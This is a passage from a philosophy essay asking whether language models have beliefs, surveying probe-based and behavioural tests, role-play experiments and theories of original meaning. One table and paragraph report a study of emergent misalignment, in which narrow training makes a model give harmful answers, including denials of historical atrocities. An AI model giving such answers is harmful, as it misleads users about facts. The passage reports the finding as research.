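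The obvious reply is that the machine has only linked one symbol to another. An old library catalogue might have a card for "Twain, Mark" that reads "see Clemens, Samuel". A clerk who had never heard of either name could follow the card to the right drawer without learning that both names belong to a man who wrote novels. Likewise, the computer finds "6" because of where the two marks are stored, which is a fact about form. If someone replaced every "6" in the machine with "@" and changed the rules for addition to match, the machine would run as before.

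Dietrich's argument does show that the shape of "x" cannot explain what the machine does with it. When the machine adds 1 to "x", it gets 7 if the variable's value is 6 and 12 if the value is 11, although the letter is the same. The machine can also make a mistake in the look-up, such as fetching the value of a different variable. We can say that "x" denotes "6" in this limited sense, but a machine could have any number of such links without representing anything outside itself.

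Suppose, though, that a thermometer on the roof supplies the value of "x". Then "x" leads to "6" when the temperature is six degrees, so "6" is now connected to the weather. But the thermometer makes that connection, and the look-up would work the same way if someone unplugged the thermometer and typed in the numbers. Dietrich himself allows that computers, at least those of 1989, may not be "understanders".

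### Original and derived meaning

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because shoppers use the word that way. A shopper's thought that she has run out of milk seems to be about milk even if nobody reads it. John Haugeland called the meaning of such a thought original and the meaning of the list derived, and John Searle drew much the same distinction. If the distinction is sound, an engineer can correctly say that a calculator's state stands for 7 even though all of the state's meaning, like the list's, comes from people.

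In Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses an English rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. Readers outside find his answers excellent, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a machine could think only if it had the same causal powers as a brain. This requires a thinking machine to resemble a brain, but not to resemble its interpreter, so a Martian with nothing like a brain could in principle check whether a machine met the requirement.

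According to Dietrich, Haugeland set a different condition. He thought that to understand ordinary language, computers would need a sense of the world they inhabit and the creatures they deal with, as well as the sense of themselves that he had found missing. This leaves open the possibility of a machine one day succeeding.

A calculator's numerals clearly get their meaning from its makers, who decided what they would stand for. Othello-GPT is a harder case, because nobody decided that a pattern in its activity would stand for "my disc", and its interpreters had to discover that it did. But people invented Othello and labelled its squares with names like C5 and D6, so some of the network's meaning may still come from them. The meaning of the ant's record of its distance from the nest doesn't depend on people, yet few would call that record a belief. Original meaning is therefore not enough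 for belief, even if it is necessary.

Dennett has argued that original meaning is not necessary for belief, because nobody has it. If a machine's states get their meaning from its designers, he reasoned, human states get theirs from natural selection, which shaped our brains to serve the survival of our genes. Anyone who rejects this argument has to explain where original meaning comes from. Causal and evolutionary theories of content are attempts to explain this.

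### Four conditions for a belief

Language models raise the question more sharply than calculators do, since people are tempted to say that the models believe things. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) begin by responding to the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who had written that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. They answer that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model might likewise track which sentences are true because doing so helps it predict text.

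Economists can infer what a person believes from the bets she accepts, but nobody knows how to pay a language model for winning a bet. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine its output. They set four conditions for calling such a representation a belief, each of which is a matter of degree.

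The first condition is accuracy. On subjects the model should have learned, the representation should mostly mark true sentences as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with Davidson's charity and, like him, would begin with plain matters of fact before moving to subjects such as monetary policy. But sentences whose truth nobody disputes also tend to be easy to verify online and widely accepted in the West, so a probe could be detecting one of those properties instead. In earlier work, they had tested a probe that classified common facts with more than 80% accuracy. After they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, roughly the level of chance.

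A representation should also be coherent. If a model marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. If it marks two sentences as true, it should mark their conjunction as true. The probes that failed on negated sentences also failed this test. Coherence alone would not be enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe may also be fairly coherent.

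Uniformity means one method of reading should work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Some weak evidence against it comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction in a model's activity that separates true from false statements could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose researchers alter a model's activity so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably using the representation they altered. Marks and Tegmark ran simpler tests of this kind, changing a model's activity while it judged whether statements were true. Broader tests are harder to design because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker,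 and nobody knows enough about a model's aims to predict how it would act on them.

The early probes met the first condition only on a narrow range of sentences and did badly on the second. The evidence on the other two was mixed. These results are at least two years old and may not hold for current models.

None of the conditions requires a model to have a brain or an upbringing like ours, although accuracy does require it to agree with its interpreters about the obvious. Uniformity is also odd, because a model could come to satisfy it without changing, if somebody invented a better probe. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and accept that what counts as a uniform representation depends on the methods available. Such a requirement is reasonable for deciding when it is useful to talk about beliefs, but less so for deciding whether a model has any.

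### One number behind sixteen answers

On the interpretationist view of belief, as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman summarised it in 2025, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Nobody has to find anything inside a language model to show that it has beliefs in this sense. The view is close to Dennett's, and it makes whether language models have beliefs largely an empirical question.

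Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a way to test it. They gave models 500 cases of each of three tasks: judging whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, they asked for 16 different responses, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then checked whether a single number, *z*, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, would predict the rest. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief.

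For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they used the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)],

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The number β measures how sharply the model's choices depend on its belief, and α allows for a general leaning towards or against acting. Suppose that missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering a needless test. A rational doctor should then order the test whenever the probability of disease is above 1/3. If *z* is 1/2 and α is 0, a model with β = 1 orders the test 67% of the time, and one with β = 5 does so 97% of the time.

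The most capable models fitted this picture well. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve them. The predictions also held up when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the subjects and tested it on the third, and when they did the same with different ways of describing the stakes. Weaker models were much less predictable.

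Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that it can, for capable models and yes-or-no questions. Ascribing beliefs here also meets the condition Bennett set to exclude thermostats, since a single belief brings together a probability, a bet and a medical decision that would otherwise have little in common. Smolin and Wilder made their predictions using decision theory, without asking what they would have done themselves.

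But a conventional program that calculated a patient's risk and applied whatever threshold it received would pass the kidney test perfectly. Anyone who denies that such a program has beliefs will want more evidence than this before ascribing them to a language model. The desires in the experiment also came from the instructions, which specified what was at stake. And *z* may not be about kidneys, since a model could give the same 16 responses by estimating what a well-informed doctor would write about the patient. Any belief such a model had would be about doctors.

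It is also unclear whether the believer would be the trained model, which is the same in every conversation, or the model as it runs in one conversation. Smolin and Wilder investigated this by letting models reason about a case for a while and then questioning several separate continuations of the same reasoning. The inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so for some purposes it makes more sense to ascribe them to one run of the model than to the trained model.

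### Playing a part

A third candidate is the character that a model plays. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot's behaviour is best understood as role-play, without ascribing human mental states to it. A chatbot playing Aristotle will say that the Sun goes round the Earth, but someone who thinks of it as an actor will not conclude that the chatbot itself believes this.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such a change inside the model Llama 3.3 70B. They had it play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and collected false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They used a probe to measure how strongly the model's activity marked each statement as true, on a scale where the average false statement scores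 0 and the average true one scores 1.

Written instructions made the model claim the character's identity every time but barely changed its representation of what is true. Training had more varied effects. To test how firmly a trained model held a false claim, Sturgeon and colleagues put the claim into one of the model's earlier answers and then told it that many experts disagreed. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

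| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a broad tendency to give harmful answers that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. The last row of the table therefore concerns other false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, and the probe score rises for these claims.

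The first row fits Shanahan's account. A model trained on 300 answers talks like Darwin, but it usually abandons the aether when challenged. The second row is harder to interpret because the model mostly defends the false claims and reasons from them, but its probe score has risen only slightly. An interpretationist would have some reason to say it now believes them, while someone looking for an internal mark of truth would have little. They would disagree in the same way about an actor who defended Aristotle's astronomy at dinner and used it to plan his telescope observations.

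The probe may be measuring how likely a statement is to appear in a text rather than belief, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures give some reason to suspect this. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the short training, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have started at nearly 0.4. Many people once wrote that the aether carries light, and the probe may have been responding to that.

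### Full minds and generalised attitudes

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems like ChatGPT have the full range of beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from what anyone can observe, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and rely on connections between mental capacities. For example, one might say that whoever answers a question correctly usually knows the answer, and that whoever knows something also believes it. Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to start from a machine's low-level details and object that it is "just" a predictor of words.

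Cappelen and Dever's argument is much stronger for a current language model than for the airline computer in Davidson's example. Someone could resist the argument's first step by pointing out that the airline computer also answers questions, yet Davidson denied that it knew when the flight left. But the airline computer has no further capacities for the connections to lead to. Unlike a current language model, it cannot say what a flight is or suggest a later one if the passenger oversleeps.

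However, their starting point is less neutral than it looks. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that philosophers have traditionally built human features into their theories of language and mind, but claims that people's judgments about chatbots reflect the same habit. If so, anyone who observes that ChatGPT "answered" may already be comparing it to a person answering.

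David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, avoids the argument over minds by proposing to ascribe "generalised propositional attitudes", which need not be mental states. A thermostat has them because it represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it should be 70, and we can say this without deciding whether it believes or wants anything. Chalmers thus concedes the word "belief" to Stich, at least for now, but keeps the explanations that Dietrich wanted.

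Chalmers also explains why researchers need more than a list of the concepts active in a network. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents that it should kill humans or that it should not. Whether the system represents a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about matters equally. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, and so acquires the goal of making that move.

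Such a record would solve Lewis's problem of working out what a person believes from the physical facts about him. Lewis did not regard this as a practical task, since nobody knows enough about anyone's brain. Researchers can look up almost everything about an artificial network, but Chalmers thinks that current methods fall well short. In a 2022 experiment, researchers found the part of a language model most important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome". The altered model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as anyone who believed the tower was there would. Stich's Dave8 has a similar gap in his inferences, and people may hesitate to ascribe a belief to the model for the same reason.

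Lewis would have written each entry in the record as a sentence of the interpreter's language or the subject's. Chalmers allows that some attitudes may fit neither language. Interpreters will then need a new notation, and even that may capture the content only imperfectly. On Stich's account, an entry in that notation would not be a belief report, because the interpreter would have no content sentence to utter.

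### Machines that write like people

A biologist who wants to say what an ant represents has to choose the words herself, but a chatbot produces its own. When it writes "I think Paris is lovely in spring", a reader can turn the sentence into a belief report by changing "I think" to "it thinks". If Stich is right that a belief report is a short performance of what the subject might say, the chatbot has already given that performance.

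Stich's three kinds of similarity help explain why the temptation to ascribe beliefs to a chatbot is so strong. A chatbot trained on human writing will agree with its readers about most ordinary things, so its surrounding beliefs seem to match theirs. It also draws many of the conclusions they would draw. Whether its words refer to the same things is more doubtful, but a conversation about Paris does not draw attention to that. If Stich is right, the same reader will be less willing to say the chatbot has beliefs after being told that it has never been anywhere. This prediction is worth testing because Stich developed his account decades before chatbots were built on language models, so they could not have influenced his examples.

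In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a debate in which some people credit models with humanlike capacities and others see only shallow pattern matching. They trace the debate to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) recommends learning from the study of animals, where researchers commonly suppose that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures.

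People wary of anthropomorphizing machines can make the opposite mistake, and Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of it. The first is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something unrelated to the ability caused the failure. In Song's experiments, models' answers to questions about grammar only weakly matched the probabilities they assigned to sentences, so someone who relied on the answers might have underestimated how much grammar the models had learned. The second is to dismiss a successful method because people do not use it. For example, someone might say that Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot add because it never carries the 1.
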